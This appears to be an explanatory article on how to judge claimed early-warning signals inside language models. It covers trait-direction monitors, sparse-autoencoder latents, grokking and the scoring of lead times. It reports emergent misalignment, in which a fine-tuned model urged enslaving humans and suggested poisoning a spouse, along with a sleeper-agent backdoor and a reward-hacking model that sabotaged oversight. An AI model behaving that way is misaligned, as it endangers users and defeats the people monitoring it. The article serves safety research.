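# Evidence standards for early-warning signals in AI model internals

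## What is an early-warning signal inside a model?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and then predicts the next word. Developers mostly judge a model by the text it produces, but anyone with a copy of the model can also record the numbers it computes along the way. Some researchers have proposed that certain changes in these numbers signal harmful behaviour before it appears in the text.

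An early-warning signal is a measurable change inside a model that someone claims will precede and predict a stated harmful behaviour within a stated period. Doctors make the same kind of claim about blood markers, and ecologists about lakes close to collapse. In each case, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on the claim. With AI models, much of the difficulty is that "early" and "predict" can each mean several things.

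### What researchers measure

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies four open models. When one of them processes a sentence like "The dentist was late", each layer computes a list of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers for each word or fragment of a word. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one text to the next.

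If we treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction is a line in that space along which some property appears to vary. To find one for harmlessness, Nghiem and colleagues put 30 ordinary questions to a model under five different instructions to be safe, and again under five instructions that lifted all safety constraints. This gave 150 activation lists on each side. They averaged each side, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length one:

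*d* = (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) / ‖*h*⁺ − *h*⁻‖

A model's position along the line is the sum of its activations after each is multiplied by the matching entry of *d*. For example, if each list has only two numbers and *d* = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (5, 5) gives a position of 7.0. If further training changes that activation to (5, 3), the position falls to 5.4.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a property from labelled examples. Trained on the activations for 500 letters of complaint and 500 letters of thanks, it will find a weighting that classifies new letters as one or the other. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries, called latents, in a very large dictionary. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 2.1 million latents on OpenAI's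 GPT-4o. One of those latents becomes active on sarcasm and satire in reported speech.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a general model on 5,000 of its own contracts. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Nghiem and colleagues saved one every ten training steps, where a step is one update of the model's weights. A behavioural evaluation examines only the model's outputs. Nghiem and colleagues put a fixed set of questions to each checkpoint, had GPT-4o grade the answers for alignment, and calculated the share that scored below 30 out of 100, excluding refusals, code and incoherent text.

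### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment has become the usual test case for internal warnings. Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues named the effect in February 2025, when they reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, each a programming request followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the data marked the code as flawed. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to rate the security of its own code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. When they asked it to rate its own alignment, it answered 40, which led them to investigate further.

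The researchers first asked the fine-tuned model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. Its answers to harmless questions were more surprising. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans, and when a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o that had not been fine-tuned on insecure code almost never did. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for a later version of the work published in *Nature*, adds that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in over 80% of cases.

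Betley and his colleagues also compared their code-trained model with "jailbroken" models, fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. The code-trained model gave malicious answers to harmless prompts far more often, so a loss of refusals alone does not explain the effect.

People went looking for internal signals because the harm turns up outside the task, where a developer who checks only the task will miss it, and because it is hard to predict from the training data. After the same training, the smaller GPT-4o mini showed misalignment only when the question asked for code. Betley's group got malicious answers by fine-tuning on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but that kind of data had no such effect on the four models that Nghiem and colleagues tested.

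### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim states that when signal S, measured by method M, crosses threshold T, it predicts harm H within period P better than an alternative that uses only the model's outputs.

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model to answer customers' letters. Its engineers measure the model's average reading on an honesty direction (S), using the same 100 neutral prompts every ten training steps (M). They report that when this average falls by more than 2 units (T), the model will within the next 50 steps (P) give false answers to more than 5% of a fixed list of 200 customer questions (H). They also report that this alarm comes sooner than any they could get by reading a sample of the model's answers at each checkpoint. The main strength of their report is that a test could show it to be wrong.

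An early-warning claim needs all of its parts to be testable. If the engineers say only that "something inside the model shifts", they can't be wrong, because something always shifts among the thousands of numbers in each layer, and they can choose which number mattered once they know how the run ended. If they name the honesty direction but not the method, a colleague who reads it from other prompts or at another layer will get a different figure, and nobody can say whose is right. Honesty readings drift a little in any training, so without a threshold the engineers have to judge for themselves whether an alarm went off. If they define the harm only as "the model behaves badly", a single rude reply counts as a success. Even a specific rate means little without the list of questions, because Betley's model was misaligned in 20% of its answers or in 5.9%, depending on what people asked it.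 And if the engineers don't say how soon the harm should follow, no alarm can be shown to be false, because the harm could still happen later.

The comparison with outputs is easy to forget because an internal signal can precede a failure even when the outputs already gave an earlier warning. Suppose the honesty alarm goes off at step 40 and false answers pass 5% at step 60. If the engineers could have read a few dozen answers at step 30 and found 2% of them false, they could have had their warning before the alarm, and the insurer has no use for the honesty direction.

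Nghiem and colleagues come closer than most to specifying every part of an early-warning signal. Their signal is a shift along seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (readiness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They measure it on 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint, then use a statistical model fitted on other fine-tuning runs to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate passes 6%, and the harm it is meant to warn of is a measured rate of misaligned answers above 6%.

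The monitor gave advance warning in only four of the 24 runs that became dangerous. In 16 runs the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the harm, and in four it came afterwards. The paper therefore recommends the monitor as a cheap screen for deciding when to run the expensive behavioural evaluation, not as reliable advance notice. Because that evaluation also defines the harm, the monitor can be cheaper than it but not more accurate. The only other method compared that doesn't require access to the model's internals is training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, which missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. Training loss is a weak baseline, and a small sample of answers from each checkpoint would have been a fairer one.

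### Three meanings of "early"

In the most natural sense, a signal is early if it appears at one checkpoint and the harm appears at a later checkpoint of the same training run. The interval between them is the lead time, which a developer can use to stop the run or change the data.

A signal can also be early within a single answer, if the activations of a model whose weights no longer change reveal a harmful reply before it is complete. Nghiem and colleagues mention work by Wilhelm and others (2026) that detects reward hacking, the exploiting of flaws in how a task is scored, while the model is still generating text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) of a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Their detector reads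 the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Such a detector can be used to block a reply, but it doesn't warn that a model is becoming dangerous, since the sleeper agent was dangerous all along.

A signal can also be early in terms of dose, appearing at a smaller share of bad training data than the misbehaviour does. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data, using 6,000 examples each time. They found that a latent they call the "toxic persona" was already more active at 5% bad data, where the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only at much larger shares, 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They write that monitoring such latents could help detect undesirable behaviour "earlier".

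This series orders the models by how much bad data each one received, not by time. The researchers measured every model after its training had finished. The model with 5% bad data finished training with a raised latent but never misbehaved on that evaluation, so as a forecast about that model, the signal was a false alarm. A run on the 75% mixture doesn't pass through the 5% model's state, because most of its examples are bad from the first batch. The experiment does establish that the latent responds to amounts of bad data too small to move the behavioural score. A measure that sensitive may well also move first within a single run, but only successive checkpoints of one run can show whether it does.

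AI companies use "early warning" in another sense in their safety frameworks, the policies that state which dangerous abilities would require them to add safeguards. In these frameworks, an early-warning evaluation checks whether a model is getting close to such an ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. Testers set tasks and score the outputs, without needing to examine activations. "Early" means at a capability level somewhat below the one that requires new safeguards. These tests measure what a model can do, whereas research on internal signals mostly concerns what it is inclined to do.

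### Detecting, predicting, explaining

The sleeper-agent detector separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. This is detection, because it identifies the model's current state. The 16 runs in which Nghiem's alarm coincided with the harm are also examples of detection, which is useful if the monitor takes fewer resources to run than the evaluation it replaces.

Prediction concerns an outcome that has not happened yet. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict its fine-grained alignment scores afterwards. This is prediction without a warning signal in the strict sense, because nothing inside the model had changed when they recorded the activations. Researchers also use "predict" loosely, for patterns they found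 in runs whose outcomes they already knew. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes come before behavioural ones are retrospective: researchers study the finished model, identify the relevant structure, and trace it back through the saved checkpoints.

An explanation must also identify what in the model produces the behaviour, which a successful probe does not do. As Barez and colleagues point out, activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use, and the usual remedy is to intervene, for example by deleting the information and checking whether the behaviour changes. The sleeper-agent detector works without any such test.

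### Counting errors

In a hypothetical set of 100 fine-tuning runs, 20 end in harm. Someone takes one reading of a signal in each run before the outcome is known.

| Reading | Runs that end in harm | Runs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | 2 |
| High | 6 | 6 |
| Low | 3 | 24 |
| Very low | 1 | 48 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

If the alarm goes off at "high" or above, four of the 20 harmful runs raise no alarm, a false negative rate of 20%. Eight of the 80 harmless runs raise one, a false positive rate of 10%. The share of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value) depends on both rates and on how common the harm is.

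Both rates depend on the threshold. If only "very high" counts, the false positive rate drops to 2.5%, but the signal misses 50% of the harmful runs. If "low" counts as well, the signal misses 5% of the harmful runs, but the false positive rate is 40%.

Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful runs caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run has a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless run. The harmful run has the higher reading in 1,356 pairs and 176 are ties, so the AUROC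 is (1,356 + 88) / 1,600, or about 0.90.

A good AUROC doesn't determine a monitor's error rates at a particular threshold. Two of the simpler monitors that Nghiem and colleagues tested had the same AUROC, 0.939. One missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones, while the other missed 18.9% and raised false alarms on 4.8%. A developer most worried about missing dangerous checkpoints would choose the first, and one who has to investigate every alarm by hand might prefer the second.

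Their full monitor, with all seven directions, did much better than either. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%), raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones (2.0%), and reached an AUROC of 0.989. The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 runs, and neighbouring checkpoints in a run are similar, so they amount to far fewer than 468 independent trials. They allow for this by resampling whole runs, which gives a range of 0.4% to 3.6% for the false negative rate. None of these figures measures how early an alarm comes, because they all count an alarm at the very checkpoint where the harm appears as a success.

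## Can a model change inside before its behaviour changes?

A model can change inside before its behaviour changes, at least when it is learning a new skill. The best evidence comes from small models that learned arithmetic, grammar, or facts about invented people. In each case, researchers found a mechanism forming inside the model while its scores on the task were still poor. But training pushed these models directly towards harmless skills, whereas emergent misalignment is a side effect of training on something else, so we can't assume that harm develops in the same order.

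### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer version of the network behind language models to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, which means it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 steps its accuracy on the unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and her colleagues had first reported this kind of delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022. Someone who saw only the test scores would have seen no progress for thousands of steps and then a sudden success.

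Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network was computing. It turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents this angle by its sine and cosine, and combines the angles for *a* and *b* with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

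The result is the angle for the sum. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, only 0.002 below the correct one. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The correct answer scores 1 at all five, while a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores lower at the others.

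To check this account, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output scores and measured the loss. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

Nanda and colleagues then applied the same operation to earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, so it is low once the clock method alone can solve the task. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only those five frequencies are removed. It is low while the network relies on memory and rises as the network starts to depend on the clock method. They call these two losses progress measures, meaning quantities that change smoothly as a mechanism forms and start to change before the behaviour does.

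| Training steps | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls | The network memorises |
| 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises | The clock method forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | The memorised answers disappear |

The jump comes late because of weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. For a long time the network has both the memorised answers and the general clock method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains in its summary of the experiment that the memorised answers act as noise that drowns out the clock method. Once the clock method works, the memorised answers are unnecessary, and weight decay removes them.

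The clock method therefore began to form about 8,000 steps before the test loss dropped. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network without weight decay. Its excluded loss never rose, and it never learned to solve unseen sums. This is encouraging for the use of excluded loss as an early-warning signal, although the paper plots only one such run.

A monitor could not have given this warning during training, because the five frequencies come from the finished network. Another network, trained on 40% of the sums, ended up with the frequencies 17, 43, 49 and 55. The researchers also tracked how concentrated the network's weights were in a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which ones. That measure rose slowly at first, and sharply only after step 9,400, when the test loss was already falling. They write that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. The delay also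 depends on the set-up. With 60% or more of the sums to learn from, the network generalised straight away.

Later work supports the basic account but has not produced a general-purpose measure. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also divides grokking into three stages and finds that weight decay prunes the frequencies the network doesn't need. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) introduced two new measures for other kinds of modular arithmetic. One tracks progress well for addition and the other for multiplication, so even changing the operation can require a different signal. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments apply to the training of large language models.

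### Grammar and facts

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words, and tracked it throughout training. BERT contains attention heads, components that control how much each word draws on every other word. After training, some heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by linking a verb to its object.

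The researchers tracked how well these links matched a standard grammatical analysis of 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, BERT's loss dropped steeply. The grammatical links appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and the BLiMP score rose sharply later in it. This happened in all three runs, which differed only in their random starting point. When the researchers penalised the links throughout training, BLiMP accuracy after 100,000 steps was 67% instead of 74%, and neither jump clearly appeared. By suppressing the links for only part of training, they could shift when the links formed, and the grammatical ability still came afterwards.

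This is good evidence that the links form before grammatical ability and are a sign that it is coming. It is weaker evidence about how good at grammar the model will become. Across runs with different random starting points, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the links and the model's abilities.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters (adjustable weights) on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model on sentences worded differently from those it had seen about that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. They also calculated the lowest loss a model could reach using only how common each birthplace is, with no information about any individual.

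The model reached that level quickly and then stayed there. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. The model started to learn who was born where only after the plateau.

During the plateau, the model was learning which words to draw on, although its predictions of the facts were not improving. To show this, Zucchet and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns (which words each position draws on) at successive checkpoints. They then trained new models from scratch, replacing each new model's attention patterns with those from one of the checkpoints. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and with patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

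The researchers also measured how strongly the model attended to a person's name when it was about to state an attribute. This attention rose throughout the plateau. Unlike restricted loss, the measure doesn't depend on details of the finished network, so a developer who knew what to look for could have tracked it during the run. It is hard to use as a warning signal, though, because it was very low in the first phase of training. The attention patterns at steps 500 and 1,000 were worse for learning the facts than those of an untrained model, so a monitor designed to track steady progress would have been misleading at the start.

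A model's internals and behaviour can change at the same time. Barez and colleagues describe research on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. In the models studied, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training, and the models became much better at using earlier context over the same period. On that evidence, the heads would provide concurrent detection rather than early warning.

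### Was the behaviour really standing still?

Even if all these experimental results are correct, behaviour may have been changing all along, with the tests too coarse to detect it. If so, a better behavioural test would have detected the change as early as the internal measure did.

This objection comes from an argument about larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

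In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps in language models' test scores come from the scoring method. For example, a test might mark a sum with a five-digit answer correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. The model scores 3% when *p* = 0.5, 33% when *p* = 0.8, and 77% when *p* = 0.95. The score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even if the model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

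"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether an apparent jump in arithmetic ability across OpenAI's GPT-3 family came from how the ability was measured. The paper rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of marking each answer right or wrong, and the jump became a smooth improvement. A test with 100 questions can't register an accuracy of 0.1%, so the paper also kept the strict scoring and enlarged the test. The smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the task at all, then scored above chance.

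Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of those claims were based on one of two all-or-nothing scores, which recorded either whether the model ranked the right option first or whether its answer matched the target exactly.

They were comparing models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model and to tests for harm. The misalignment score described earlier counts answers graded below 30 out of 100. If fine-tuning lowered every answer from 90 to 35, the measured rate of misaligned answers would stay at zero, even though the average grade would fall by 55 points.

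The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't explain away the delay between internal change and better performance in the grokking experiment. The loss on unseen sums depends on the exact probability the network gives to the right answer, so it is not an all-or-nothing score. It still showed no improvement for thousands of steps while the clock method formed.

A broader version of the objection is stronger: the early progress was, in a sense, already in the outputs. Nanda and colleagues calculated both of their progress measures from the network's output scores, which they converted into frequencies, keeping only some of them. The ordinary test loss did not show this pattern, and nobody would have known to look for it without reverse-engineering the finished network. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a mechanism can form before performance improves, but weaker evidence that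 only access to activations or weights could reveal it.

Each BLiMP grammar item is scored all-or-nothing, but Chen and colleagues report that the jumps remain when they use continuous measures instead. The grammatical links appeared before the grammar score jumped, but BERT's loss, which is also a measure of behaviour, began its steep drop at the same time as the links appeared. Someone watching the loss would have known just as early that something was happening, though not that it concerned grammar.

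The experiment on invented biographies gives the strongest evidence. Zucchet and colleagues measured the model's knowledge with a continuous loss on the words that state the facts, and compared it with the loss a model could achieve without knowing anything about the individuals. The loss stayed at that level while the attention patterns improved. A finer behavioural test might still find a change, but scoring the same test more leniently would not be enough.

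Research since 2023 has not ruled out genuine jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into a group that acquires the ability and a group that doesn't. Barez and colleagues cite findings of sharp changes in continuous scores within single training runs. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

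A study of harmful behaviour can partly answer the objection by using a continuous behavioural measure from the start. Besides counting harmful answers, researchers can record the probability the model assigns to each reply in a fixed list of harmful replies at every checkpoint. This requires access to the model's output probabilities but not its activations. If the internal signal still changes before these probabilities do, a coarse test is a much less likely explanation.

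### Rare harms and small samples

Even a well-chosen behavioural test can detect a change late if it samples too few answers. If a developer samples 300 answers from a checkpoint and finds none harmful, they can rule out a harmful-answer rate above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a rate just below that. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of finding no harmful answers in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

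By the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. This comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for small *p*. With 50 answers and no events, the limit is about 6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 such answers. The rule assumes that the answers are independent and that the questions represent those the model will face. Three hundred answers to the same question provide little evidence about how the model would answer a different one.

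An internal measure can detect a small shift with fewer prompts than a count of harmful answers would need. Every prompt adds a number to the internal average, whether or not the answer is harmful, so a hundred prompts can be enough. The internal measure may then seem to change first only because it is more precise.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the true rate of harmful answers doubles every ten steps. The table shows the chance that a developer who tests every ten steps has seen at least one harmful answer by each test.

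| Step | True rate | Chance with 50 answers per checkpoint | Chance with 1,000 answers per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 14% | 95% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 30% | More than 99% |
| 40 | 0.8% | 53% | More than 99% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 79% | More than 99% |
| 60 | 3.2% | 96% | More than 99% |

The first harmful answer will more likely than not have appeared by step 40 with 50 answers, and at step 10 with 1,000. An internal alarm at step 20 would therefore look 20 steps early with 50 answers and 10 steps late with 1,000, although the model and the alarm are the same.

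When harm is defined as a rate of bad answers above some limit, rather than as a single bad answer, small samples can mislead in both directions. If the limit is 5%, a checkpoint with a true rate of 3% will exceed it in about 19% of samples of 50 answers. Over a long run, one such sample can easily make the harm seem to start earlier than it did, so that a useful alarm looks late. A study that reports lead times should therefore also report the number of answers sampled at each checkpoint and the uncertainty in each measured rate.

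### The gaps between checkpoints

Researchers see a model only at its checkpoints. Suppose they save one every ten steps, and the alarm first appears at step 40 and the harm at step 50. The signal crossed its threshold between steps 30 and 40, and the harm began between steps 40 and 50. The recorded lead time is ten steps, but the true one could be anywhere between 0 and 20 steps.

In 16 runs, Nghiem and colleagues found that the alarm and the harm first appeared at the same checkpoint, so either could have come first by almost ten steps. In general, a recorded lead time is uncertain by up to one checkpoint interval in each direction, before allowing for sampling error. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by saving checkpoints more often, or by returning to the last checkpoint with neither alarm nor harm and repeating that stretch of training with more frequent saves.

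Checkpoint spacing matters less when the gap is large. An error of a few hundred steps would hardly affect the 8,000-step gap in the grokking experiment. It would matter more in the grammar study, where both jumps fall within about 10,000 steps and some missing values are estimates based on the checkpoints on either side.

### Thresholds and smoothing

A lead time also depends on the thresholds researchers set for the signal and the harm. For example, both might rise in a straight line from 0% of their final value at step 0 to 100% at step 100, so that neither comes before the other. If the alarm goes off when the signal reaches 10%, and the harm counts only when it reaches 50%, the lead time is 40 steps. If the thresholds are swapped, the alarm goes off 40 steps after the harm is counted.

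Anyone who chooses the thresholds after seeing both curves can get almost any answer. Fixing them beforehand prevents this, provided there is a reason for each. The harm threshold should be the level at which the developer would intervene, for example by stopping the run. The alarm threshold should depend on how much the signal varies in harmless runs. Reporting the lead time for a range of harm thresholds also helps, since a warning that disappears when the threshold moves from 5% to 3% is of little use.

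The 8,000-step figure for grokking is open to this criticism. It spans the steps between when the progress measures begin to shift and when the test loss begins to plunge, and Nanda and colleagues chose both points after seeing the curves. Restricted loss bends downwards again when the plunge begins, so an alarm set at a low value of restricted loss would have gone off much later.

Smoothing can create a false lead time. Researchers often reduce noise by replacing each reading with the average of that reading and its neighbours. Suppose checkpoints are ten steps apart, and a signal is 0 up to step 50 and 1 from step 60 on. A centred average over five checkpoints gives step 40 the mean of the readings at steps 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, which is 0.2. If the threshold is 0.1, the alarm goes off at step 40, before the signal has changed, because the average includes the later reading from step 60.

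An average over the current checkpoint and the four before it avoids this. With the same threshold, it gives the alarm at step 60, when the signal changes. A higher threshold would delay the alarm, but a monitor in use would have the same delay. Later data can also leak in if researchers express each reading as a percentage of the highest value in the whole run, or fill in a missing checkpoint using the next one.

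The grammar study shows the difference between dating a change and raising an alarm. Chen and colleagues define the moment of a jump in a measure *f* as the step *t* at which this quantity is largest:

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

This formula compares the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the last Δ steps to find the sharpest upward bend. It is a reasonable way to date events in a finished run. But with the paper's example Δ of 5,000 steps, the result for step 20,000 can't be calculated until step 25,000. Even then, a sharper bend might come later. Since the grammatical links led the BLiMP score by less than about 10,000 steps, waiting for this formula would have used up at least half of the warning time.

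### Scoring whole runs

Once the alarms and harms have dates, the most common way to score the alarms penalises early warning. It treats every checkpoint as a separate case, so an alarm raised before the harm appears counts as a false positive.

In a hypothetical run with ten checkpoints, at steps 10 to 100, the harm starts at step 70. Two monitors each raise an alarm and keep it on, the first from step 40 and the second from step 70. If each checkpoint is scored separately, the first monitor has three false positives (steps 40, 50 and 60) among six safe checkpoints, a false positive rate of 50%. The second has none and gets a perfect score, even though only the first gives the developer time to act before the harm starts.

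The figures quoted earlier for the trait-space monitor probably reflect this effect. If Nghiem and colleagues used the same predictions for both counts, the early alarms in four runs must be at least four of the monitor's five false positives.

Scoring by run avoids the problem. Each run that turns harmful counts once, and it counts as warned if the first alarm came within the stated period before the harm. It counts as not warned if the first alarm came at the same checkpoint as the harm, came later, or never came. An alarm earlier than the stated period counts as false, as does any alarm in a run that stays harmless. For the run above, with a stated period of 50 steps, the first monitor gave a warning 30 steps ahead and the second gave none.

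Some runs end too soon to score. If an alarm goes off at step 90, the stated period is 50 steps, and training stops at step 100, nobody knows whether the harm would have come by step 140. Counting that alarm as false may understate the monitor's accuracy, and leaving out such runs can bias the result if developers tend to stop the runs that worry them. Where possible, researchers should continue the run in a safe test environment until the period ends. Otherwise they should report these runs separately.

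Reports of lead times also need to include the false alarms from harmless runs. A monitor that went off at the first checkpoint of every run would be useless, yet it would have the longest possible lead time whenever harm followed within the stated period.

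## Have internal signals come before harmful behaviour in training?

In the studies so far, internal signals have mostly appeared together with harmful behaviour rather than before it. The most direct test followed 24 fine-tuning runs in which models became harmful, and the internal signal came first in only four. OpenAI's toxic persona latent responds to amounts of bad data too small to change a model's answers, but the researchers compared finished models, not the stages of one run. The warnings that clearly preceded harm came from the models' written output, so detecting them did not require access to activations.

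### Small doses of bad data

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent by comparing GPT-4o with copies they had made misaligned. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and recorded the activations at the middle layer. They calculated how much more active each of the sparse autoencoder's 2.1 million latents was after fine-tuning than before. They averaged this increase over nine models, each fine-tuned on bad answers in a different field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and selected 1,000 latents with large increases.

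A latent can become more active without affecting the answers. To find the latents that do affect them, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000, adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model was writing. They took the latents that caused the most misalignment, adjusted the strength of each so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and ended up with ten.

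The latent with the strongest effect ranked only tenth by increase in activation. It activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role, so the researchers call it the toxic persona. When they steered GPT-4o towards it, the model answered like a cartoon villain. When they steered the misaligned models away from it, misaligned answers became less common. These experiments are good evidence that the latent can influence behaviour, but they don't show whether it changed before the behaviour did, because the researchers steered models that had finished training.

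The increase in the toxic persona latent alone separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones, including models fine-tuned on correct answers in the same fields. The test was retrospective because the researchers had chosen the latent using nine of the misaligned models and measured it on questions known to bring out the harm. When they instead ranked latents by their activity on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent was still among the top 100. A developer who didn't yet know what harm to look for might have found it by inspecting those 100 latents.

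The case for early warning rests on the mixtures of good and bad data described earlier. At 5% bad data, the latent was already more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. These mixtures are a fairer test because the researchers had chosen the latent using models trained entirely on bad answers.

Much smaller models show a similar gap. In exploratory tests on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, activations shifted noticeably when 5% of the training data was bad medical advice, but judges saw little wrong with the answers until all of it was. With a better set of questions, that threshold fell to 50%. So part of the gap came from the choice of questions, and the same may be true for GPT-4o.

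Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their misalignment evaluation, yet its toxic persona latent was more active than before the training. The model was already misbehaving in ways that evaluation didn't cover. On other tests it showed more deception, more invented facts and more sabotage of oversight. The latent's activity therefore reflected existing harm and was not an early warning. The same could be true of the models trained with 5% bad data, and a wider range of tests would show whether it is.

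The researchers propose this kind of method as an early-warning system, but they leave to future work whether it can identify misalignment before it appears. They also note that their task was relatively easy because they already knew what the harm was, a grader could recognise it without much sampling, and the fine-tuning was brief.

### Following single runs

To find out whether internal signals come before harmful behaviour, researchers have to measure both repeatedly during the same training run. Nghiem and colleagues did this while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

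They derived their seven trait directions from each model before fine-tuning it, so the outcome of a run could not influence them. At each checkpoint they averaged the activations over the 115 neutral prompts and calculated how far this average had moved along each direction:

drift = (*h*ₖ − *h*₀) · *d* / ‖*h*₀‖

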